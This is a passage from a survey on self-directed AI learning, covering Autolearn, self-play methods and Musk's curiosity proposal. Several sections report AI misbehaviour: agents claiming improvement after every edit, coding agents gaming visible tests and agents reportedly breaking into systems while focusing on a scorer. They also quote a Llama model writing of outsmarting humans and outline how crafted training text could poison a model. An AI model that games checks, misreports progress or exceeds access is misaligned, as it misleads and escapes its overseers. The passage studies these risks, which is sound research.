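For comparison, Choi also fine-tuned the model on the raw text of the flagged passages. Each version answered each of 21 questions about the discoveries 50 times. The average share of correct answers was 26.9% before training, 29.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.1% after Autolearn. Most of the gains came from a few questions, such as one about the material beneath a new graphene semiconductor. The original model answered this one correctly 6% of the time, the fine-tuned one 28% and the Autolearn one 48%. Choi found significant improvement on five questions and significant forgetting on three.

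Choi then kept the question-and-answer training but held $\beta_2$ at its usual value. The average was again 31.1%, so varying $\beta_2$ with the model's own verdict had no detectable effect. The rise from 6% to 54% on the graphene question, reported in the paper's abstract, came from this simpler version. The format of the training text seems to explain the gains. Choi expects varying $\beta_2$ to matter in larger experiments, but nobody has shown this yet.

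The paper's main measure of success is the *perturbation gap*. It compares perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprise, on a paraphrase and on the original passage:

$$\text{perturbation gap} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the paraphrase}}{\text{perplexity of the original}}$$

A model that has memorised the wording does well on the original but not on the paraphrase, so its gap is large. The gap was 2.204 before training, 2.194 after the best run of ordinary fine-tuning and 2.098 after Autolearn. Choi concludes that Autolearn produces understanding instead of memorisation.

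Autolearn had the lower ratio, but ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of the paraphrases more. Multiplying each ratio by the perplexity of the originals gives a rough perplexity for the paraphrases of 18.8 before training, 15.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.2 after Autolearn. Ordinary fine-tuning had the higher ratio only because it improved predictions of the originals even more. It went through the text three times and Autolearn only once, but it also did better when each made one pass at a higher learning rate, with a rough perplexity of 13.3 against Autolearn's 15.1.

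Autolearn had the smaller gap in all four models Choi tried, but for Microsoft's Phi-4 the difference was only 0.001. Choi also reports that Autolearn made the main model better at rejecting the falsehoods. At one learning rate, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 42.1% to 50.5%, compared with 47.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 19 such questions, so the two methods would have differed by less than one question.

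Choi describes the method as self-extinguishing, because a passage that the model has learned should no longer surprise it. After three rounds of training, the model's surprise at four of the 20 discoveries had fallen below the threshold. The drop depends on training the model on the passages themselves. When Choi used only the questions and answers, surprise fell less, and the method would have kept flagging the same passages. The full training set therefore included the raw text of all 40 flagged passages, half of which were false.

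### Influence through the training text

Anyone whose text Autolearn reads can try to steer it with a passage that is new to the model and fits what it knows, although nobody can steer it with votes or ratings. Choi has published the code, and anyone can download Qwen3, so a manipulator could keep testing and rewriting a false passage until it passed. Publishing the same passage several times might also work, because the verdicts vary so much.

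Research on deliberately implanted falsehoods suggests that the passages most likely to pass are also most likely to have a lasting effect. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims, using synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides repeating the claim, the trained models usually applied it in related tasks, such as writing recipes or code for a smart oven, and defended it when another model argued against it. Giving a reasoning model more time to think didn't reliably change its answer.

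Claims that contradicted basic knowledge took hold less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Citing credible people and institutions in the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well how firmly a claim would take hold from the probability the model gave it before training. A consistency check is meant to measure something very similar to that probability, so even a good check would tend to let in the falsehoods that are hardest to remove.

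A plausible story can spread from training text into a model's answers. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people faced legal action, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text. Afterwards, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, although most of the questions didn't refer to arson. The same model mentioned them in 3 answers after training on corrected posts, and in 1 after training on neutral text.

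Tian and Rizoiu also trained eight models on obviously false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used each model's yes-or-no answers to choose among eight cities in a game. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Conversely, some models still preferred the right capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the false one. Direct questions, which Choi relied on to see what the model had learned, can therefore miss some of a false text's influence.

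The number of documents a manipulator needs depends on the goal. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, while 100 were not. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones trained on over 20 times as much clean text. But a false fact that contradicts other training text has to compete with that text, while a rare phrase has no competing associations. In Slocum's experiments, false claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

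Autolearn might need far fewer, because it selects unfamiliar passages and trains on them intensively. In Choi's experiment, one passage and its questions, repeated three times, raised the graphene answer from 6% to 48%. That answer was correct, but the method has no step that would have stopped a plausible false answer from rising in the same way.

Outsiders can also get text into training data without owning a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment left on a random web page would end up in a typical training set:

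$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive the conversion to plain text, and the share of those that pass the developers' filters. At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which automated software could do. The team simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, so spam defences could make this harder.

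Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The largest model's preference for the promoted company rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when this text made up 0.1% of the training data. Later training on instructions, without the planted text, reduced the rise from 19 points to less than 3. A model that keeps learning from what it reads after release would not automatically get such a correction.

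One of Autolearn's precautions might help the manipulator. When a check fails, the model trains on a note that repeats the claim and marks it as uncertain. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false can make them treat it as true. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on documents denying that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres still predicted that he would easily beat an amateur sprinter. Stating the correct facts in the documents helped more, but across six claims the models still accepted the false version 39.9% of the time on average. Choi's notes are few and express doubt instead of denial, so their effect could be smaller, but they don't supply a correct fact either.

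*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, under questioning, models abandoned falsehoods supplied in the prompt more readily than falsehoods written into their parameters by training on documents.

A learned falsehood can also affect later checks, because the model compares new passages with what it has already learned. A manipulator could first publish a modest false claim and later a bolder one that fits it. Nobody has tested this on Autolearn. Choi does warn that learning from one source in sequence can make the result depend on the order, and recommends rotating between sources. The method also has no built-in way to undo an update. Choi suggests storing new knowledge in adapters, small sets of added parameters that developers can remove, which would keep the learner open to correction.

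### Who decides what counts as learning

Autolearn has run-time independence, but people wrote its prompts, set its threshold, chose its documents and decided what would count as success. The perturbation gap is one person's definition of understanding, and it directly affects the updates because Choi's program stops training after the gap rises two rounds in a row.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that claims of autonomous learning generally depend on such choices. A benchmark has to specify what counts as evidence of an ability, so it contains a theory of that ability. Developers then build systems that do well on the benchmark, and over time those systems come to define the ability, so the benchmark can no longer reveal what they lack. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking a fixed target once people aim for the measure. Kalaitzidis goes further because he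 thinks the target itself changes.

Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems that learn without human-run training. One part of their design learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to use each. They propose to test the system by counting how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system prepared by engineers for these tests could score as well as one that directed its own learning. He also points out that the rules for switching between the two kinds of learning are fixed in advance.

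He would rather test the mechanism. Researchers could cut off a system's feedback from its surroundings to see whether its learning changes, or compare it with a system whose data and mode of learning someone else controls. Choi's run with a constant $\beta_2$ was a control of this sort, and it showed that one supposedly self-directed part of the method made no measurable difference.

One weakness of the argument is that a test chosen by people doesn't make the learning itself dependent on them. The choice matters when the results feed back into training, as the perturbation gap does, or into decisions about which designs to develop.

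Kalaitzidis also derives his own requirements from theories that people chose, including cybernetics and the psychology of Lev Vygotsky. He concedes that these theories are partly incompatible and that, taken seriously, they undermine the idea of a single autonomous learner. Every artificial system might fail that standard, and it would then be useless for comparing designs.

Many engineers would also be satisfied with a system that learned new tasks as quickly as a person, whatever its mechanism. Kalaitzidis replies that two systems that perform equally well on a test may not do so elsewhere. Researchers could check this, and he says they should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions as well as it does. He hasn't yet made that comparison.

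## A model that sets its own tasks and lets a program judge the answers

Autolearn could compare a new claim only with what the model already believed. For some questions, a computer can supply the answer instead. Running a short program shows what it returns, regardless of what a rater or a model expected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a language model, which invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them while Python determines which answers are right. (This is a different Zhao from the one who led the work on rewarding confidence.)

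### Inventing and solving puzzles

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model can turn this into three kinds of task:

- *Deduction*: given the program and the input 3, find the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- *Induction*: given a few pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also gives the right outputs for other inputs, which the model can't see.

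For deduction and abduction, a round of training works like this:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program. The method rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The model attempts the puzzle, and Python checks its answers.
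4. The update rewards the model both for setting good puzzles and for solving them.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1. For setting a puzzle, the model's reward depends on its solve rate $\bar r$, the share of its attempts that succeed:

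$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the model never solves or always solves earns 0. One with a solve rate of 0.25 earns 0.75, and one with a solve rate of 0.75 earns 0.25.

Zhao and colleagues say that this reward favours moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for the hardest puzzle that the model solves at least once. Both descriptions can be right because the model makes a limited number of attempts. If each of $n$ attempts has a chance $p$ of success, the average reward is

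$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the reward is zero. The recent system in *More* (2026) uses the same kind of reward with eight attempts per puzzle. The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. A puzzle with a 5% chance of success gets an average reward of only about 0.29, because the model usually fails all eight times.

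### Difficulty is not the same as learning

The reward is meant to estimate how much the model would improve by practising a puzzle, but it measures only how often the model succeeds. For example, a program might scramble its input with a long series of multiplications and return 0 or 1. If the model can't follow the arithmetic, it will guess correctly about half the time, so the reward will stay near 0.5 even if practice teaches the model nothing. A reward for learning progress would then be zero. Running the program twice won't expose the problem, because its output is always the same. Zhao and colleagues don't report this problem, and asking the model for puzzles unlike its earlier ones may help prevent it.

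A model can also get stuck at one level of difficulty. In *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, a proposer with a weak bonus for variety ended up setting problems at a single, hard level. The solver's accuracy fell as training continued and averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. A stronger bonus raised accuracy to about 51%, and replacing half of each batch with curated problems raised it to 58.3%.

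In Absolute Zero, the reward for setting puzzles made only a modest difference. When Zhao's team trained the model to solve puzzles but not to set them, its average score was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full method and 39.8% before training. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on puzzles that Python could check.

### Results without curated problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The table shows Absolute Zero and the best-scoring model in their comparison that had the same starting model but trained on curated problems.

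| Starting model | Training | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder, 22,000 coding problems | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 maths problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |

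The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero scored 50.4%, beating the previous best model's 48.6% by 1.8 points, but the two were trained from different starting models. Among the models that started from Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on curated maths problems beat Absolute Zero, also by 1.8 points.

The improvement in mathematics is more striking because Absolute Zero trained only on programming puzzles. It raised maths scores by 15.2 and 10.9 points, while the models trained on curated coding problems gained 0.65 points on average. Larger models also gained more overall. A coding model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that used curated problems.

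While working on a puzzle, the Llama model also wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that the method still needs oversight. The passage is weak evidence that the model had such an aim, since language models can produce all kinds of text. But the training had no way to discourage such reasoning. Python checks only the final answer, and if that is right, the update makes everything the model wrote before it more likely.

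### Majority votes instead of Python

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also have a model invent its own problems, but without a program to check the answers. They make two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

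minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if half of the answers agree, 0.5 if the share is 0.25 or 0.75, and 0 if they all agree. The Solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers agreed, with the most common answer treated as correct.

The difference between majority voting and Absolute Zero matters most when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose a program returns 8 and the model answers 7 in every attempt. A majority vote would give every attempt the full reward. Absolute Zero gives every attempt −0.5, and because the baseline is an average over all puzzles of the same type, the update makes 7 less likely.

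Program execution is therefore a third way to judge answers, besides a rater's score and the learner's own beliefs. Like the self-grading methods, it has run-time independence. It is also more independent of the learner than they are, because the learner becoming surer of an answer doesn't change what Python returns. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) accordingly describes Absolute Zero as "grounded" self-play and R-Zero as "ungrounded". The model can still influence its rewards by choosing which puzzles to set.

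Yet R-Zero, the ungrounded method, did better in Huang and colleagues' comparison. It raised the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.9%, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.4%. R-Zero also led in maths for the other three models. The maths tests favour R-Zero, because it trains on maths questions and Absolute Zero trains on code. On general reasoning tests, the two methods were nearly tied for one model, R-Zero led for two, and Absolute Zero led by 16.0% to 11.1% for the fourth. The comparison also covers only 45 training steps, and majority votes often work well early in training.

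Every model trained with R-Zero got worse after enough rounds, although larger models improved for longer. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the largest, with 4 billion, kept improving for three. According to earlier figures on the *R-Zero* project page, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points in maths, 5.5 of them in the first round.

Part of the reason may be that the Challenger earns the most for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, where a majority vote is an unreliable way to find the correct answer. According to VentureBeat, the researchers found that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the questions became harder. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that the reward measures only the Solver's confusion. A badly worded question can cause as much disagreement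 as a difficult one. Huang and colleagues rely on their filter to remove many such questions, and without it the model's average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 26.7%.

### When checking is easier than solving

Running a program is one of several ways to check an answer without asking a person. He et al., who studied how intrinsic rewards sharpen a model's existing preferences, describe others. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can verify it in seconds. He et al. argue that a model can train for much longer on such checks than on its own confidence, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes.

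Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A model can prove a mistranslated theorem and earn the full reward, so someone still has to get the translation right. This matters in practice because AlphaProof, one of the systems He and colleagues discuss, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language.

He and colleagues also tested whether a model could check its own answers if checking was easy enough. They used the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 27, one solution is 5 × 6 − 3. Finding it takes some searching, but checking it takes only two steps of arithmetic. The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then judged it under a separate prompt, and its verdict was used as the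 reward.

Both models did much better on new puzzles than models rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the model trying to exploit its judge. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising.

A judge that accepted everything would also reach 50% once the model solved half of the puzzles, so the improvement in the solutions is better evidence. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts tested, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

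He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model. The reward probably works because the model can do the arithmetic the check requires, whereas checking an answer about the capital of Australia requires the same knowledge as naming it.

### Agents that report progress every time

Many goals can't be checked by arithmetic or by running a program once. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied an AI agent that repeatedly edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep the new version. The evaluator's role was similar to that of an update criterion, although this was not training because the agent's parameters never changed.

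The two independent researchers wrote a program that simulated visitors and counted signups, and kept it on a network that the agent couldn't reach. They compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six edits. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| What decided whether to keep an edit | Accepted edits that brought no gain or did harm | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 76.7 |
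| A stronger model that read the site and the changes | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulated signups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 edits. When its own claim decided which edits to keep, signups reached an average peak of 95.0 and then fell as harmful changes stayed on the site. The stronger model caught some of these changes, but it also rejected about 38% of the edits that would have helped.

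Park and Choi then set a task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted no edits by mistake, while half of the edits accepted on the agent's own claim still achieved nothing. So the stronger model could judge well when it could see the evidence. On the signup task, it could see that an edit looked sensible but could not know how visitors would respond.

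This is a small pilot, and the researchers chose the four features that determined the simulated signups, including page size and the amount of text. With different choices, the agent's edits might have helped more often. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail in real website experiments too, citing a report that about two-thirds do. They claim only that there is a gap between judging a description and measuring a result, not that they know its usual size.

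### What a checker can miss

The simulator also rewarded the agent for removing the email verification step, a change that many site owners would reject, because signups rose by 7. The stronger model rejected the same change because it would let in unverified accounts. The simulator measured signups correctly, but the people who wrote it had not included a measure of signup quality.

Absolute Zero's checker also depends on choices of this kind. People selected the three types of puzzle, listed the banned packages and decided what counts as an equal answer, so the criterion lacks independence of origin. They can also change any of these rules during training, so it lacks independence of correction too. Some of the rules are approximate. Zhao and colleagues exclude programs with random results because they are hard to grade, but they test for randomness by running each program only twice. A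 program that gave an unusual output one time in a hundred would pass this test about 98% of the time.

Few tasks have even an approximate checker. *LongZero* (2026) notes that researchers have extended self-set tasks to games and agents, and *Search Self-play* (2025) has a model write search questions whose correct answers come from a preset list. Essays and advice have no list of correct answers. *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong check with scores from a judge model, but those scores again depend on a language model's beliefs.

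A learner may also satisfy a checker without doing the task. The programming models did this when they wrote tangled code that passed only the easiest tests. Park and Choi cite SpecBench, a study in which coding agents passed visible tests more often than hidden ones. The gap grew steeply on longer tasks. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test. METR said the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

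## The proposal that a maximally curious AI would be safe

Ring and Orseau left open whether people would be safe around an ideal knowledge-seeker. Elon Musk thinks they would be. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, as Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023). He argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting than humanity.

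The blogger Scott Alexander replied three days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), which also quotes Musk's case against the main alternative, programming morality into an AI. Musk said that somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could turn into its opposite, which is called the Waluigi effect after Luigi's evil double in Nintendo's games.

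### The argument in full

Musk gave a longer version in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, published as *Elon Musk* on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that a mind has to exist to understand anything, so an AI that wants to understand the universe will want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms. In his view, it will also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can't observe if humanity is gone. He added that destroying humanity would gain it very little, perhaps a few more robots identical to those it already has.

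The last step of the argument is the strongest. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. In return, it would keep its only source of information about how a civilisation like ours develops.

Musk called this the best goal he could think of, but didn't claim it was certain to work. He also said that people would not be in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so the proposal is meant for a world in which people can no longer correct the AI.

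xAI's official documents rely on other safeguards as well. In its risk framework from August, xAI (2025) described its models as a help to people in understanding the universe, but it listed loss of control as a major risk and set out thresholds for managing it. In the December version, xAI (2025) kept both. That month Musk named truth, beauty and curiosity as what matters most for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). By the following June, xAI (2026) gave its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", a phrase that leaves out curiosity.

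One of the August framework's thresholds was very lenient. It treated the risk of loss of control as acceptable if a model was dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A model could lie in 49% of cases and pass, so passing would be little evidence that xAI had trained a truth-seeker. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls this threshold crazy, and disputes that the mission promotes safety at all.

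### Being interesting is not the same as being treated well

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. Researchers have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. A curious AI might similarly let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

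The formal definitions of curiosity support this objection. An information-seeking agent's utility doesn't depend on the welfare of whatever the agent observes. If a cruel experiment and a kind one are equally informative, the agent has no preference between them.

Patel similarly pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had created protected zones for them instead. This only weakly supports his argument, because people protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, which is separate from curiosity. Musk also said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, that humanity was its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. This too would give the AI an aim that curiosity alone doesn't supply.

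### Something more interesting than people

Patel also objected that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that people are at least more interesting than rocks, but a maximally curious AI would compare humanity with every possible use of the same matter. Suppose that leaving people alone yields 100 units of information a year, bare rock yields 1, and a zoo of newly designed creatures on the same land yields 120. The AI would build the zoo, even though people yield far more information than rock.

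Musk's reply about identical robots helps his case if the AI already has such a zoo on Mars. A second one on Earth might then yield only 60 units, and people would survive. But the AI could make the second zoo different from the first. Patel suggested a million varieties of robot, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make its robots differ. Musk's argument works only if people are more informative than anything the AI could design to replace them, and he gave no reason to expect that.

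### Experiments, records and an empty universe

Destroying humanity is irreversible, which gives a patient learner a reason to wait until it has nothing more to learn from people. Good records would weaken that reason. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and run simulations from the scans. He suspects that most simulations would be crude, because ones that need little computing power would be enough to learn the general principles. The AI could still learn from real people wherever the simulations were wrong, but it would keep them alive only if it valued that information more than whatever else it could do with the Earth.

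It also matters whether the AI aims to learn or to have everything understood. thezvi notes that it is easiest to predict where humanity will go if it goes nowhere, and that nobody would like some of the ways to make the universe easier to understand. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and therefore empties it. An AI that seeks new information would have no such motive, since it could learn nothing more from an empty solar system. It would have some reason to preserve complicated things that it can't yet predict, so this version of curiosity suits Musk's argument best. But it might still prefer to study people by interfering with them.

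### Nobody knows how to train the aim

All these objections suppose that developers could make an AI maximally curious, which Alexander doubts. Developers could reward every action that looks curious and punish every action that doesn't, until the AI explores lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, but many different aims would produce the same behaviour. For example, the AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and so want to stop people from having children because new people would make the world more complicated.

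Developers could avoid guessing at the aim by rewarding a formula for curiosity directly, as researchers have done with agents in mazes and games, but these formulas have known faults. Alexander suspects that something boring, such as random noise, would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than people do. Agents that stare at a noisy television are a small-scale example.

He grants that every developer has trouble training a chosen aim into an AI, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder. If training almost instilled the intended aim but not quite, the results could be unusually bad. A curious AI might also prefer studying insects to helping with safety research. He also worries that such an AI would be of little use in an office and so would be tested less on ordinary work, though this concern is weaker now that xAI's mission includes being helpful.

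When Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating on their rewards, Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel answered that an AI could respect physics and still deceive people about what it had done. We also can't infer a builder's purposes from a working rocket. Patel mentioned scientists who had made real discoveries under the Nazis and the Soviets, and Musk replied that they couldn't escape the system they were in. That may excuse some of them, but Musk's reply accepts that good physics can serve bad ends. Musk's more practical suggestion was to build debuggers that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin inside the model. These would help whatever the AI's aim was, and they depend on people to inspect and repair the AI.

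### What attracts even a critic

Alexander says he feels "deep affection" for the plan. He values curiosity, and he finds it creepy to program one culture's morality into an AI. Giving AIs exactly our present values could also end moral progress. Some people who once accepted slavery came to reject it by noticing that it contradicted their other principles. He would like an AI that could reason about morality in that way and perhaps go further.

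But Alexander doesn't think Musk's plan avoids imposing someone's choice. Musk would still decide what the AI wants, and he couldn't take the decision back. The criterion would lack independence of origin, but it would have independence from correction if the AI became too powerful to stop. Independence from correction is the more dangerous of the two to get by accident. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. But such an AI is only as good as whoever gives the orders. Alexander hopes that many people would have their own AIs and keep one another in check.

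He also sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and in his experience it refused to praise him. If the effect were real, he adds, a maximally curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring moon dust to people.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

An AI could treasure humanity and still destroy it by accident while finding out how things work. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result about how much exploration is too much. Their agents seek rewards between 0 and 1 in a world that could follow any computable rules. An agent explores enough, in their sense, if its behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible whatever the rules are:

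$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1, for every computable world } \nu$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward the agent can expect from its policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most any policy could get from the same point. This demand seems modest. Even an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

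Suppose an agent has pressed a button ten times, with bad results, and never presses it again. In one possible world, everything up to now has been the same, but the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule this world out, and if it lives there, it will always get less reward than it could have. To be sure of doing well in every possible world, it therefore has to press the button again. The same argument applies after every later press and to every other action, so the agent has to keep trying everything forever.

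Now let each attempt at something have at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent. Then

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ attempts}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. It is certain to be destroyed eventually unless it loses the ability to destroy itself, a loss that Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem covers any event, so the agent will also eventually cause the end of humanity or see it happen, unless that event passes permanently out of its reach.

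One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. By never trying, he accepted that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't leave such a possibility untested.

The result assumes that opportunities for the dangerous action keep recurring and that the risk doesn't shrink towards zero. The proof also assumes that no strategy in the real world brings nearly perfect rewards forever, although the known agents of this kind keep trying everything even without that assumption. Most importantly, the result requires the agent to do well in every computable world. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, doesn't meet this requirement and may stop exploring. In one example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. After a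 failed test at step 100, the agent believes there is only a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever give a reward. Another test would be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action.

The theorem is about reward-seekers, so it doesn't prove that every curious AI would be deadly. An information-seeker tries to avoid traps that would end its learning. But the theorem does apply to two agents that explore as an ideal knowledge-seeker would, and that decide when to explore by how much they expect to learn. Also, something that kills people need not be a trap for the AI, which could go on learning afterwards.

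Cohen and colleagues also designed a safer agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that it hands over control less and less often and eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. It could still make a disastrous mistake when acting on its own beliefs, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

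### Borrowing people's sense of what is interesting

Musk assumes that an AI would be interested in the same things as people. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argue in *OMNI* (2023) that no formula has captured what people find interesting. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations, and one rewarded for learning progress could rearrange cutlery in slightly new ways forever, because it can learn each arrangement.

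Their solution was to use a language model, whose training text includes a great deal about what people find interesting or boring. For each task, their program measures the recent change in the agent's success rate and picks tasks with a large change more often. It then gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to judge which others would be interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, the program multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001, then rescales all the chances to add up to one.

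The researchers tried this in Crafter (a two-dimensional game like Minecraft), a grid world called BabyAI, and a simulated kitchen. In Crafter they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

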